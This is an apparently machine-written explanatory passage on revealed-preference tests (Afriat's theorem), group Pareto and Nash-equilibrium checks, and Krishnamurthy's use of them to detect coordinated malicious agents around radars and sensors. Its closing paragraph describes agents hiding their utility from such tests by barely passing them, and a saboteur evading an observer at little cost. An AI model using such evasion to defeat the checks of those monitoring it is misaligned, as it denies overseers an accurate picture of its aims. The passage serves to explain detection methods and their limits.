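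The check compares an agent's choice with the other options within its budget. Suppose a shopper has \$10 a day. On Monday fish cost \$1 and loaves \$2, and the shopper buys two fish and four loaves, although four fish and two loaves would have cost \$8. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four fish and two loaves, although Monday's basket would now have cost \$8. The shopper chose each basket when the other was cheaper, so no utility that increases with the amount of food can explain both days. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of choices is consistent with maximising such a utility exactly when it contains no contradictory cycle of this kind.

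For a group, the observer varies a "probe" that serves as the prices. For example, a drone might vary its manoeuvres and record how several radars divide their power when tracking it. In one test, the observer knows the group's total response and a lower bound on each member's part. A mixed-integer linear program then determines whether the choices could be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse.

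Another test checks for Nash equilibrium play in a concave potential game, in which a single function describes every player's incentive to change its action. Krishnamurthy applies it to malicious agents moving around a field of sensors, treating each agent's distances from the sensors as its response. The test needs only a linear program, which has 2,500 constraints and 200 unknowns for three agents observed 50 times.

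Passing either test is evidence of coordination but not of malice, because a loyal team that works well together would also pass. The observer would have to infer the agents' aims from the reconstructed utilities, and many different utilities usually fit the record. Restricting the second test to potential games keeps it meaningful, since Krishnamurthy warns that every possible record might pass in general games. The restriction to concave potential games also rules out the stag hunt, because a strictly concave potential allows only one equilibrium and the stag hunt has more than one.

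Agents can also hide their utility from such tests. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar can do this by changing its responses until they only just pass the single-agent test, while losing as little performance as possible. An observer can then be much less confident in the utility it reconstructs. In the radar examples Krishnamurthy cites, a small loss of performance was enough to hide the utility well. A saboteur who knew which test the observer was using might do the same, and give up much less than it would by copying a loyal teammate every morning.
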